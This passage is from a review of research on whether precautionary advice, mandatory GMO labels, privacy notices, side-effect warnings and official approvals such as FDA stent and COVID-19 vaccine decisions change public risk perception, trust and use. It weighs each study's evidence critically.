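The first two effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. The third could be zero. On a typical seven-point danger scale, an effect of 0.16 is just under a quarter of a point. If we picked at random one person who had read about precautions and one who had not, the first would give the higher danger rating about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if reading about precautions had no effect.

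In his thesis, Böhmert found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. However, the average for phones rests on only five studies, and Wiedemann took part in three of them. For electromagnetic fields in general, Wiedemann's group found larger effects than a Dutch group did, probably because the two used different texts. The analysis also covered recommendations from any source, including activists. It therefore supports the claim that precautionary advice makes people slightly more worried, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a government tightens a limit.

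### Who becomes more worried?

Boehmert, Wiedemann and colleagues (2017) examined whether the average effect hid differences between people. They had 298 Australian students read either a basic text about exposure limits or the same text with a precaution attributed to "some experts", such as a strong recommendation that young children should not use mobile phones at all. The precaution raised the perceived threat from phones and lowered trust in health protection, both by about 0.3 on the same kind of scale as Hedges' *g*. It did not significantly change the perceived threat from masts.

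The effect was clearest among women who were not generally anxious. With the precaution, their predicted threat rating for phones rose from 1.96 to 2.53. Anxious women's rating rose from 2.31 to 2.62, a change too small to be statistically reliable. This fits the idea that a safety measure alarms people most when they had thought the product safe. However, the researchers had not predicted this pattern and tested many combinations of traits and outcomes, so it could partly reflect chance.

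British focus groups contradict the idea that precautionary limits make people more afraid. Böhmert summarises a 2006 study by Timotijevic and Barnett, who held nine group discussions about the government's precautions. Participants who were already worried tended to have concerns about the precautions, while those who had paid less attention to the risk seemed somewhat reassured. Group discussions cannot isolate cause as an experiment can, but they give people time to talk through what a policy means.

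In the Australian study, students rated masts as more threatening if they had already answered questions about phones. This difference (0.46) was larger than the precaution's average effect on any of the ratings. If question order can change ratings that much, a shift of 0.16 after reading a paragraph is weak evidence of lasting fear.

### Does the contradiction cause the alarm?

The Innsbruck texts said that existing limits protected people adequately and then described calls for more protection. A reader could reasonably wonder why anyone would want more. Members of the British focus groups noticed the same tension in their government's advice. One called it "quite contradictory" to report no evidence of risk and then recommend caution, and another suspected that officials "know more than they're letting on". If such suspicions drive the effect, a regulator might avoid it by explaining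 why it is being cautious.

The meta-analysis cannot test this explanation because it included only texts that said harm was unproven, so every precaution in it came with the apparent contradiction.

Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, tried to remove the contradiction. They divided 1,717 Australians from the general population into six groups. One version of the text explained that the precautions were there to help people who were concerned, whatever the science showed. This explanation made no significant difference to perceived risk. But the researchers did not check whether readers found the new version more consistent, and there was little added alarm to remove. The average danger rating was 4.21 out of 7 after the basic text and 4.35 after the precautionary one, which was not a significant difference.

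The same experiment tested whether people would feel safer if they understood why the precautions worked. Some participants read a longer text explaining that exposure falls sharply with distance and that phones usually contribute more of it than masts do. They had more confidence in the precautions, but they also rated phones used without precautions as more dangerous, at an average of 5.05, compared with 4.55 among people who had read the precautions alone. Explaining why a headset helps meant telling readers that the phone was their main source of exposure.

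Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) measured consistency directly in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*. They registered their predictions in advance and surveyed 2,169 people in Germany and Greece. One group read that there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits but that some uncertainty remained. A second group also read practical tips for reducing exposure. A third read the tips and an explanation of the difference between prevention, which addresses a known risk, and precaution, which addresses a possible one.

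| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Basic text | Tips added | Tips and explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger if one takes no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger if one takes precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation protection authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in reducing one's own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |
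| Consistency of the text | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.36 |

People who read the tips found the text more consistent, which counts against the contradiction as a general explanation. The contradiction could still matter for official limits, because a tenfold cut in a limit suggests that the old limit was too high, while advice to use a headset need not cast much doubt on a statement that phones are safe.

The tips did not significantly raise worry or lower trust. They made using a phone without precautions seem more dangerous, but not using one with them. We would expect this if the advice both signals a danger and offers protection against it. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more alarm because many described institutional measures, such as limits, which leave people dependent on others' decisions. No experiment has yet directly compared institutional measures with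 precautions people take themselves.

The group that read the added explanation scored highest on all three measures of perceived risk, and significantly higher than the group that read only the basic text. Perhaps people took the amount of information as a sign of how serious the problem was, or thought about the problem for longer. The explanation in the 2016 experiment was also the longest text in its study, so neither experiment can separate the effect of the content from that of the length.

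### From a paragraph to a policy

Real precautions often go unnoticed. The British health department issued a leaflet about mobile phones in 2000. According to Böhmert, fewer than a third of a population sample interviewed in 2004 recognised its recommendations. When asked about each one, 40 to 50 per cent said it increased their concern and 20 to 30 per cent said it reduced it. These answers probably reflect existing views of phones as much as any change in concern, for the reasons Graham and Coppock give, but they suggest that the same advice can reassure some people and alarm others.

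A higher rating does not necessarily mean that someone is afraid. In Böhmert's study of 298 students, those who had read about precautions scored no higher on a standard questionnaire about current anxiety. Böhmert was testing the claim, made by Burgess (2004) and others, that precautionary messages create fear. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018) looked for physical effects, using an information sheet from the German radiation protection agency. Participants then sat near what they believed was a working wireless antenna. Those who had read the precautions reported no more symptoms than the others.

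An unfavourable official finding about the technology itself seems to have had little influence on what people planned to do. In May 2011, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified phone radiation as "possibly carcinogenic". A poll described in eWeek's *Mobile Users Brush Off Reports of Cell Phone, Cancer Link* (2011) found that 80 per cent of mobile users had heard the news but fewer than 20 per cent intended to do anything about it. Cousin and Siegrist found that people changed how they used their phones, but that is no reason to think they gave them up.

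Some evidence also suggests that protection can increase acceptance when people expect it to reduce their own exposure. Freudenstein, Wiedemann and Brown (2015), in *Exposure Perception as a Key Indicator of Risk Perception*, surveyed 2,454 people in six European countries and found that describing a hypothetical reduction in exposure from masts made the masts more acceptable. Most of the precautionary texts in the other experiments promised readers no such benefit, so their findings are compatible with this one. However, people who accept a mast in a hypothetical scenario may not accept a real one near their home.

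None of these experiments followed people as their own government tightened a limit and the new rule became routine. Comparisons between countries provide only weak evidence. Greece has stricter exposure limits than the international commission recommends, yet in a 2010 European survey cited by Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues, 75 per cent of Greeks thought that the authorities did not protect them adequately from electromagnetic fields, compared with an EU average of 58 per cent. The strict limits may have been a response to public worry rather than a cause of it. A difference-in-differences study comparing Switzerland, which cut its limits tenfold, with a neighbouring country that left its limits unchanged would be a better test.

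## Do labels and notices required by law act as warnings?

When American states debated compulsory labels for GM food, opponents feared that shoppers would read the label as a warning. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk acknowledges in Purdue University's *Ag economists* (2018) that he had voiced the same concern. Supporters replied that a label would give shoppers control and show that food companies had nothing to hide.

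A fall in sales of labelled food would not settle whether labels act as warnings, because people who already dislike GM crops can use a label to avoid them without becoming more worried. Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*, note that participants in earlier studies were willing to pay, on average, over 40 per cent more for non-GM food. That figure reflects what people think of GM ingredients, and a label could let them act on this opinion without changing it.

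Costanigro and Lusk's *The signaling effect of mandatory labels on genetically engineered food* (2014) tested whether people who saw a GM label became more concerned than people who saw the same product without one. It found no consistent, statistically significant difference, according to *GMO Labels Don't Scare Shoppers Away* (2015), an article by EWG, a group that campaigns for labelling. But the participants made hypothetical choices, and such labels were not yet on store shelves in any state.

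### Opinion in Vermont

From 1 July 2016, Vermont required packaged food to carry the words "produced using genetic engineering", or "partially produced", if GM ingredients made up more than 0.9 per cent of its weight. A federal law overrode the requirement before the end of the month, although labelled packages stayed in shops for longer.

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) is a difference-in-differences study of the episode. It combines 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, collected in three rounds before the labels appeared and two afterwards. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more opposition or concern.

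| Survey round | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Between the pooled survey rounds before the labels and those after, the gap in opposition between Vermont and the rest of the country shrank by 0.28 points, or about 7 per cent of the level Vermont would otherwise have reached. The study's headline figure, a 19 per cent fall in opposition, comes from a model that gives Vermont and the rest of the country separate trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising, so its projected score after July 2016 was 3.67, compared with an estimated 3.08. The difference of 0.59 is 19 per cent of the lower score, but 16 per cent of the projected score, which is the more usual base for a fall.

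Both estimates depend heavily on when the surveys took place. Opposition in Vermont was highest four months before the law took effect and lowest four months after. By March 2017 the gap was almost the same as in March 2014, and wider than in March 2015. The figures therefore show no sign that the labels caused lasting alarm, but they are poor evidence that the labels reassured people for long.

Something other than the labels may have caused the peak. Kolodinsky and Lusk argue that Vermont had no campaigns aimed at swaying voters, because legislators passed the law without a referendum. They also found no significant change in how many Vermonters reported seeing information about genetic engineering. But campaign leaders told Adalja and colleagues that they had run local events after the law passed, and the state ran its own campaigns and consultations in 2015 while drafting the detailed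 rules. If this activity had raised opposition by March 2016, opposition may have fallen later partly because the debate had died down. With only one state affected, researchers cannot statistically separate the effect of the labels from that of anything else that happened in Vermont at the time.

Respondents to the two surveys also answered different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed using GM ingredients in the food supply. People elsewhere reported online how concerned they were that GM food would pose a health hazard in what they ate over the next two weeks. A constant difference between answers to the two questions cancels out, but the answers might have changed differently even without the labels. The Vermont question also did not measure perceived risk. Someone who objected mainly to secrecy might stop opposing GM ingredients once companies disclosed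 them, without thinking the food any safer.

*Do Labels Make A Difference* (Pazuniak, 2018), a master's thesis that Kolodinsky supervised, found that support for GM food also grew in Oregon and Colorado after voters there rejected compulsory labelling, though less than in Vermont. Pazuniak suggests that even the idea of transparency reassures people, but concedes that advertising against the proposals could explain the change in Oregon and Colorado.

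### What shoppers did

Sales data suggest that the political debate affected shoppers more than the compulsory label did. Adalja and colleagues compared breakfast cereal sales in Vermont with a weighted average of sales in Maine counties that had shown similar buying patterns. The market share of cereals with a voluntary non-GMO label rose about 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in the comparison counties between May 2013, when the labelling bill passed Vermont's lower house, and March 2016, before compulsory labels appeared. The researchers found no further change in sales of GM or non-GM cereals after the law took effect.

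The same happened in states where labelling proposals failed. Adalja and colleagues studied 17 non-GMO cereals that went on sale in several states during peaks of legislative activity. These cereals averaged a market share of 0.65 per cent, and the researchers estimate that the figure would have been 0.46 per cent without the extra public interest. Proposing a rule can evidently draw attention to a supposed hazard even if the rule never takes effect.

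The finding that the label itself had no effect is less certain. The biggest cereal companies had begun labelling nationwide in April 2016, so shoppers in Maine saw many of the same labels. The six-month estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points in GM cereals' market share to a rise of more than 5.

*Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling* (2022) found a different result for soup. In July 2016, sales of labelled soups fell by 5.9 per cent in Vermont relative to Oregon and Washington, while sales of non-GMO products rose by 2.5 per cent and organic products by 1.7 per cent. The researchers chose a manufacturer that had labelled its soups nationwide months before the law took effect, according to Grow's *The Food Label Effect*, an article in a University of Wisconsin magazine. Shoppers in all three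 states could therefore read the same words on the packaging. The law attracted more attention in Vermont, and that attention explains the fall better than the label itself does.

The effect did not last. Once the federal law displaced Vermont's, sales of organic and non-GMO products returned to their earlier levels, and sales of the labelled soups rose by 6 per cent up to the end of 2017. The researchers plausibly take the rise as a sign of improving attitudes, but the evidence comes from a single manufacturer, which had also advertised its openness about GM ingredients.

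IPM Newsroom's *GMO food labeling has been required in the U.S. for a year* reports that federal law has required disclosure of bioengineered food nationwide since January 2022, usually by a small seal or a line of text with the word "bioengineered". Adalja and colleagues predicted that this rule would have little effect in the short run unless large public information campaigns accompanied it. Bio.News' *Consumer habits unaffected by foods labeled for bioengineered ingredients* cites a public radio report in which some experts said that shoppers were not noticing the labels. These are the experts' impressions, and better evidence will be hard to get because the rule took effect in every state at once, leaving none for comparison.

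### Privacy notices that drive customers away

Protective information can put people off even when it describes real safeguards. In *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, Brough, Norton and colleagues (2022) compare a privacy notice to bulletproof glass, which protects people but also reminds them that someone might shoot. In a field study and five online experiments, privacy notices mostly made people feel less secure, although most of the managers surveyed had expected them to make customers feel more secure.

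The field study took place at Borrowell, a Canadian financial technology company that asks new customers for their income, date of birth and access to their credit report. Brough describes the design in Today in Digital's *The Uncomfortable Truth About Privacy Consent Banners*. For seven days, the researchers randomly showed prospective customers either a link to the company's privacy policy or the same link preceded by a description of how Borrowell protected personal information. Significantly fewer people enrolled after seeing the description. Brough estimates that displaying it permanently could cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Both groups could read the same privacy policy, so the description made the protection more visible but no stronger.

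In the online experiments, formal notices lowered trust and interest in buying, even when they emphasised protection or left out worrying uses of data. Nearly 20,000 people took part in the six studies. According to Brough, the notices did not change how valuable people thought the product was. The negative effect disappeared among people who already had a reason to distrust the company. This fits the earlier argument that a protective measure raises perceived risk most when people had assumed they were safe.

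Changing the wording could remove or even reverse the effect. The researchers added statements such as "We care about protecting your privacy!" In one experiment, people were more interested in buying after seeing a notice with such a statement than after seeing no notice. Norton suggests in Ohio State University's *Online privacy notices* that these statements show that the company is on the customer's side, which matters more to people than its technical competence.

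The researchers tested this remedy only online. Brough says the text that reduced enrolment at Borrowell already explained the company's commitment to protecting customers' information, so friendly language may not always be enough. He also points out that such language gives customers no additional legal protection. If a careless company gains trust by saying that it cares, the trust is unwarranted.

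Other research on privacy notices is less discouraging. *The surprising power of a click requirement* cites several studies in which a privacy policy increased trust and made people more willing to disclose information, although trust could fall when the policy looked like a formal legal agreement. In a field experiment reported in *The Race for Data*, D'Assergio et al. (2024) found that information alone did not lead more people to consent to data collection, but combining it with persuasion worked better.

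None of this evidence measures the effect of a legal requirement itself. Brough and colleagues varied whether people saw a notice, how prominent it was and what it said, but not whether people believed the law required it. A notice may alarm people less if they know every company has to show one.

### When warnings wear off

Explicit warnings can put buyers off at first and attract them later. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) reports four small Israeli studies in which people saw advertisements for risky products, with or without a warning about side effects. Two of the studies measured how much people chose to buy, but the researchers never delivered the goods.

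| Product and timing | Average bought with warning | Average bought without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, for delivery within 24 hours | 0.75 packs | 3.00 packs |
| Cigarettes, for delivery in three months | 5.16 packs | 0.87 packs |
| Sweetener, offered immediately | 0.33 packages | 5.50 packages |
| Sweetener, offered two weeks later | 2.92 packages | 0.80 packages |

Steinhart and colleagues explain the reversal by the way people think about distant events. A warning draws attention to a specific harm, but it also makes an advertisement look honest by presenting both sides. With distance in time, thoughts of the harm fade but the impression of honesty remains. A study of an advertisement for a hair-loss drug supported this account. Immediately after seeing it, people found the advertisement about equally trustworthy with or without the warning. Two weeks later, the version with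 the warning scored 4.88 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and the version without it scored 3.35.

These numbers are uncertain because the cigarette study had 71 participants in four groups, and orders varied so widely that a few large ones could have moved a group's average. The immediate effect of the cigarette warning just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Much of the reversal came from the groups that saw no warning, whose purchases fell sharply with the delay.

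If the effect is real, it is a problem for regulators who judge a warning by people's first reactions, as Carmon argues in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warnings About Risky Side Effects Can Boost Sales*. A cigarette warning that eventually increases sales has failed, even if it creates trust. In pilot studies, the researchers also tried to test whether it mattered if a company gave the warning voluntarily, but most participants did not believe that any company would. People may therefore credit an advertiser with honesty even when they suspect that the law required the warning.

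### Why the results differ

Wording explains part of the contrast. Vermont's label named a method of production and mentioned no harm, while the Israeli advertisements warned of specific dangers. But privacy notices put people off even when they mentioned nothing worrying.

It probably matters more whether people were already thinking about the risk. Vermonters had been arguing about GM food for three years, so most of them had little to learn from a label. Online shoppers often give no thought to privacy until they see a notice about it. The soup sales complicate this explanation, because they fell in a state where the subject was already familiar. Perhaps the news coverage in July reminded shoppers of a concern they had stopped acting on.

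Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may reassure people by giving them a sense of control, though their surveys could not test this. Vermont shoppers, who could pick another cereal, had more control than Borrowell applicants, who could only hand over their data or leave. But voluntary non-GMO labels already let Vermonters avoid GM food, so the compulsory label may have added little control. Lusk's other explanation is that people saw the label on brands they trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be acceptable. Bio.News reports an estimate that up to 80 per cent of processed food sold in the United States contains GM ingredients, and a label on so many familiar products would soon look routine.

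The time since people saw the information may also matter, as the soup sales and the Israeli studies suggest. But the concern about phones that Cousin and Siegrist measured had not disappeared after two weeks.

Repetition could also weaken the effect of a notice. In *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, an interview article with the same title as the study, Beck and Sanwal asked Brough's team whether customers would react less as privacy notices became more common. The team expected that they would, because people would pay less attention to the notices, but it also expected a missing notice to become more conspicuous. In the team's final experiment, a conspicuous lack of privacy information reduced interest in buying, just as a notice did. A company that posts a notice when its competitors don't may therefore lose customers, but if the law requires every company to post one, a company without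 a notice may look more suspicious.

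## Does official approval make people use a product more?

Carpenter and colleagues' model predicts that people will use a product more if a regulator has to approve it first. This is hard to check because an approved product rarely has an otherwise identical unapproved version to compare it with. Heart stents in Europe and a COVID-19 vaccine in the United States are two partial exceptions.

### What firms have to prove

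Since 1962, a firm seeking FDA approval for a new medicine has had to prove that the medicine is effective as well as safe. Congress brought medical devices under FDA control in 1976, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. The testing a device needs depends on its risk. Devices that sustain life or could cause serious injury belong to Class III and generally need randomized trials, which can involve thousands of patients and cost tens of millions of dollars. For a device of moderate risk, the firm usually needs to show only that it is equivalent to one already on sale, which can take a few months.

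European authorities also review medicines before sale, but they leave the certification of devices to private companies called notified bodies. A manufacturer can choose any notified body that covers its type of device, and a certificate issued in one EU country is valid in all of them. Until the EU began tightening its rules in 2017, a firm had to show that a Class III device was safe and performed as intended, which it could usually do with a smaller and cheaper trial than the FDA required. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compare the European requirements to the first two phases of drug testing and the additional American ones to the third, in which large trials establish how well a treatment works.

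### What extra testing did for stents

Grennan and Town used this gap to study coronary stents, small mesh tubes that doctors insert into narrowed heart arteries. The gap arose because Congress legislated after a scandal, while European governments wanted to harmonize their national rules without adding a second layer of bureaucracy. Neither motive had much to do with demand for stents, so the comparison largely avoids the problem that governments regulate products most strictly when people already fear them.

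The data cover monthly stent purchases and prices from 2004 to 2013 at 372 American hospitals and 416 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain. European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents sold in both markets reached the United States an average of 10 months later, or 17 months later for the more advanced kind that releases a drug. But American doctors knew more about the stents they had. Firms had published trials of 86 per cent of them before they went on sale, with a median of 1,313 patients in total, compared with 20 per cent and 280 patients in Europe.

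Grennan and Town compared stents within Europe, because comparing the European and American markets directly would mix the effect of testing with other differences. All the stents had European certificates, but some were also going through American trials, and heart specialists followed the interim results at conferences and in journals. For each stent, they divided the share of patients who received it by the share who had a diagnostic scan of their arteries but received no stent. During a stent's first two years on sale, this ratio grew about 2.7-fold for stents in American trials and 1.6-fold for the rest. At first, use varied between stents by a similar amount in both groups, which suggests that doctors were about equally uncertain about them. The variation then shrank more in the group under trial, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the trials.

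These raw comparisons are less decisive than Grennan and Town suggest. The difference between the two increases is 0.56 on the logarithmic scale they use, with a standard error of 0.34, so it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Other evidence supports their case. There was no sign of this learning with balloon catheters, which faced similar rules in Europe and the United States. A stent called CoStar had looked promising in small studies, but its European market share collapsed after a full American trial found it less effective than its rivals. Doctors were responding to the trial results, so their trust was at least partly warranted.

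To estimate how much testing is worth, Grennan and Town model a doctor's choice. Leaving aside the tastes of individual doctors and hospitals, the value a doctor places on a stent is

expected quality − (ρ/2) × σ² − a term for price,

where σ² is the variance of the doctor's belief about quality and ρ measures how much she dislikes risk. Each test adds to the precision of the belief, which is 1/σ². Before any testing, σ is 0.31 and precision is about 10.4. The European tests add 18.8, and each month of an American trial adds 1.6. After the European tests, precision is therefore 29.2 and σ is 0.19. A further 12 months of trials raises precision to 48.5 and cuts σ to 0.14. The next table gives the model's estimates of what this does to use.

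| Testing before sale | Uncertainty (σ) | Scanned patients who receive a stent | Average shortfall from expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| European plus 12 months of US-style trials | 0.14 | 27.9% | $348 |
| European plus 30 months of US-style trials | 0.11 | 30.3% | $221 |

The shortfall arises because doctors tend to choose stents they have overrated, and it shrinks as they learn more. The first row is the least reliable because every stent in the data had passed European tests. The table also leaves out any effect of trial length on which stents are sold and at what price.

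Longer trials delay new stents and discourage some firms from offering them at all. A trial costs $1.6 million a month, according to an industry survey. Grennan and Town therefore simulated the European market under different rules, first assuming that this cost would deter no firms and then that it would deter some. If trials had run 12 months longer, 76 new stents would have gone on sale over the decade in the first case and 32 in the second. Even so, patients in the simulations did best when trials ran 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, which raised the net value they got from stents by 5 to 7 per cent. The American delay was close to this length. Europeans were already getting some of the benefit by learning from American trials, which reduces the possible gain to 2 to 3 per cent.

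These results contradict a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that the 1962 requirement to prove that medicines worked had left Americans worse off. Both could be right about their own markets. The best trial length falls to 7 or 8 months if hospitals have no earlier stents to use in the meantime, because waiting then harms patients more. The simulations also ignore any inventions that firms would abandon early if they expected longer trials.

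The stent study supports the main mechanism in the approval model, in which a regulator's power to veto a product makes firms produce evidence, and that evidence increases use. The study does not show that approval reassures the public, because doctors chose the stents and their patients may never have heard of the trials. FDA approval itself, which had no legal force in Europe, produced no jump in European demand.

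### When a familiar vaccine gained full approval

The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine offers the opposite kind of test, because its official status changed but the product did not. *Marketing authorization of COVID-19 vaccines across UK, EU, and the US* explains that American law allows the emergency use of an unapproved medical product if, among other conditions, no adequate approved alternative is available. The FDA authorized the vaccine on this basis on 11 December 2020 and fully approved it for people aged 16 and over on 23 August 2021.

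Polls suggested that full approval would matter a good deal. In June 2021, KFF (2021), an American health research organization, found that 31 per cent of unvaccinated adults said they would be more likely to get vaccinated if one of the vaccines gained full approval. Almost half of those who wanted to "wait and see" said the same. In a poll for the de Beaumont Foundation a few days before the approval decision, 35 per cent of unvaccinated adults said full approval would address most or all of their concerns about safety and effectiveness.

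The response to full approval was much smaller. *Full FDA approval of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine had only a modest impact*, a CNN article by Cohen, reports US health department findings that average daily doses of the Pfizer vaccine rose by 16 per cent between 23 August and 3 September, from 575,000 to 668,000. Doses of Moderna's vaccine, which still had only emergency authorization, rose by 5 per cent. Both then began to fall.

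If Pfizer's vaccine would have seen the same percentage increase as Moderna's without approval, the effect of approval was 11 percentage points, or roughly 63,000 doses a day for less than two weeks. But demand for Moderna's vaccine had been growing faster than demand for Pfizer's in the preceding weeks, so the effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, because some people may have just switched brands. The count also combines first doses with later ones.

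Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, did separate them. They forecast American vaccinations from the trend in the month before approval and from vaccinations in Britain, where the FDA's decision had no force. They then compared the forecast with actual vaccinations up to 9 September, when President Biden announced that large employers would have to require vaccination or regular testing.

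| Doses after approval | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doses | 7.4 million | 6.2 million | −16% |
| Doses completing a course | 3.4 million | 6.1 million | +77% |
| All doses | 9.8 million | 13.2 million | +36% |

The study shows no surge of new people after the approval, although polls had led officials to hope for one. First doses fell short of the forecast and second doses exceeded it, but this does not establish that approval put newcomers off or brought back people who had already started. Pfizer's second dose was due three weeks after the first, so some of the second doses in late August must have followed from first doses given earlier in the month, before the approval. The shortfall in first doses may mean only that the forecast was too high, because it extended a trend from weeks when the more contagious Delta variant was prompting people to get vaccinated.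 The forecasts are also sensitive to method, and without the British data the estimated rise in all doses falls from 36 to 20 per cent.

*COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake and Intentions Following US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Scherer, Parker and colleagues, 2022), a survey of unvaccinated adults, also found little immediate effect. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Did FDA approval impact COVID-19 vaccine acceptance?*, only 19 respondents reported getting a first dose in the two and a half weeks after approval. The researchers classed 45 people as ready to get vaccinated as soon as possible, 244 as hesitant and 224 as resistant.

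People who did get vaccinated that summer seldom gave approval as the reason. In September, KFF (2021) asked people vaccinated since June about their motives. Fifteen per cent called full approval a major reason and 2 per cent the main one, whereas 39 per cent called the rise in Delta cases a major reason. The 15 per cent figure is probably too low for the people approval could have influenced. According to a note to the survey, KFF asked only people vaccinated in August or September about approval, but calculated the percentage from everyone vaccinated since June.

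### Why the polls misled

Someone whose chance of getting vaccinated would rise from 1 to 3 per cent after full approval can truthfully answer "more likely", but will probably still not get vaccinated. KFF itself warned that many of the 31 per cent may have been expressing a general worry about safety, since 57 per cent of unvaccinated adults did not know whether the vaccines already had full approval. This would be a case of the response substitution that Graham and Coppock describe. But confusion cannot be the whole explanation, because people who knew that the vaccines had only emergency authorization were just as likely to say that approval would sway them.

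Scherer and colleagues propose two other explanations. Waiting for the FDA may have been a respectable excuse for people who did not want the vaccine, or people may have demanded more evidence after getting the approval they had asked for. Gallup found that the share of vaccine-resistant Americans who said they were waiting for approval fell sharply after the decision. Few of them can have then got vaccinated, so most must have found another reason to refuse or wait.

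People's stated plans partly predicted what they did. In *Predictors of COVID-19 vaccine uptake among adults in South Africa*, a study that interviewed the same people twice, those who wanted the vaccine as soon as possible were 27 percentage points more likely than others to have had it by the second interview. People seem to know roughly what they intend to do, but they are worse at predicting how a future event would change their minds, which is what they have to do when answering polls about future regulation.

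Approval may also have increased vaccination by making mandates easier to defend. Ten days before the decision, Altman (2021) predicted in *How Full FDA Approval Could Spur Vaccination* that approval would help employers and local governments justify requiring the vaccine. According to Gallup, the share of American workers reporting an employer requirement rose from 19 per cent in August to 29 per cent in September. Biden's announcement came in the same weeks, so approval cannot account for the whole rise. People who got vaccinated to keep their jobs also did not necessarily trust the vaccine any more than before.

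In a survey reported in DISQO's *FDA vaccine approval changing Americans’ views of vaccines and mandates* (2021), a small minority said FDA approval had lowered their confidence in the vaccine. Most of them said they did not trust the FDA or thought it had acted too quickly.

### Licences to practise

A licence to practise a trade is pre-market approval for a person. If licences reassure customers, demand for a service should rise when a state starts requiring them. American states began licensing the same trades in different years, so a difference-in-differences study can test this.

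Law and Marks (2009), in *Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws on Minorities*, did such a study of the late nineteenth to mid-twentieth centuries, but they measured who did the work rather than how much of it customers bought. Across eleven occupations, they found that licensing seldom reduced the representation of women and black workers and often increased it, particularly where a worker's quality was hard to judge. A plausible reason is that customers who could not assess a stranger's skill had relied on prejudice, and a licence gave them better information. If so, licensing increased customers' confidence in the workers they had most doubted.

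The finding is open to dispute. Klein, Powell and Vorotnikov, in *Was Occupational Licensing Good for Minorities?*, object mainly to the use of census data. A census records the occupation people report, which doesn't prove they held a licence. Law and Kim reached a compatible conclusion in a separate study of early licensing. They found the evidence more consistent with an attempt to help customers judge quality than with an attempt by professionals to shut out competitors. Neither study counted visits to doctors or sales of any other service, so it remains unknown whether licensing made people use these services more.

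### When does approval add confidence?

Approval helps most when people know little about a product. In the stent model, the gain to patients from longer trials is between 5 and 7 per cent. This falls to 0.2 per cent at most if doctors' initial uncertainty is halved, and rises to between 12 and 14 per cent if that uncertainty is doubled. By August 2021 the vaccine was familiar. Around two-thirds of American adults had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by June, so the people most easily reassured had already come forward. The August decision therefore shows how an upgrade in official status affected the people who were hardest to persuade. We can learn little from it about the effect of the original authorization, without which hardly anyone could have had the vaccine.

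Whether approval persuades people also depends on why they doubt the product. In the June survey, 67 per cent of the "wait and see" group said the newness of the vaccine was a major reason they had not had it, a concern that approval could at least address. Among those who would "definitely not" get vaccinated, 55 per cent cited distrust of the government, so an announcement by a government agency was unlikely to persuade them.

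Approval is also more likely to increase use when experts choose the product on users' behalf. Heart specialists are a small group whose job includes reading trial results and choosing devices, so a patient can benefit from their knowledge without knowing that the FDA exists. With vaccination, millions of people had to decide for themselves, and many did not know what the FDA had already decided. Grennan and Town caution that their findings may not extend to products chosen by less specialized doctors, let alone by the public.

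An approval can change minds only if it tells people something new. *Building Vaccine Readiness for Future Pandemics* notes that the full approvals of COVID-19 vaccines drew on at least six months of data, but officials had been calling the vaccines safe since the winter, and the decision was widely expected. The American stent trials, by contrast, gave doctors new results month by month. Doctors had already acted on those results by the time the FDA approved the stents, so a researcher who looked only for a jump in European demand on the day of approval would have missed the trials' effect.

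## Does it matter who the regulator is and how strictly it enforces?

Distrust of the government probably limited how far FDA approval could persuade Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccine. But agencies differ in how independent they are from industry, how harshly they punish firms and how openly they explain themselves. If these differences affect trust, a government could make its safety rules more reassuring without changing the rules.

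### State regulators, self-regulation and pledges

Maman, Feldman and Levi-Faur (2023) ran two survey experiments with a total of 1,195 Israelis for *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens' trust in firms*. Participants considered an invented financial technology firm that needed access to its clients' private financial data. The researchers varied the firm's regulation across nine designs, from traditional state regulation to industry self-regulation. People trusted the firm more when a state regulator oversaw it and less when the industry regulated itself. An earlier version of the study, *Varieties of Regulatory Regimes and their Effect on Public Trust*, reports that deregulation also lowered trust.

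In one intermediate design, a state regulator relied on the firm's pledges instead of strict oversight. This raised trust in the firm only among people who considered the regulator trustworthy. Maman and colleagues conclude that governments that want to lighten the burden on firms should first make their regulators more trustworthy. The experiment supports this advice less firmly than it supports the main result. The researchers randomly assigned the regulatory designs, but not people's trust in the regulator, and people who already trust regulators may also be readier to believe a company's promises.

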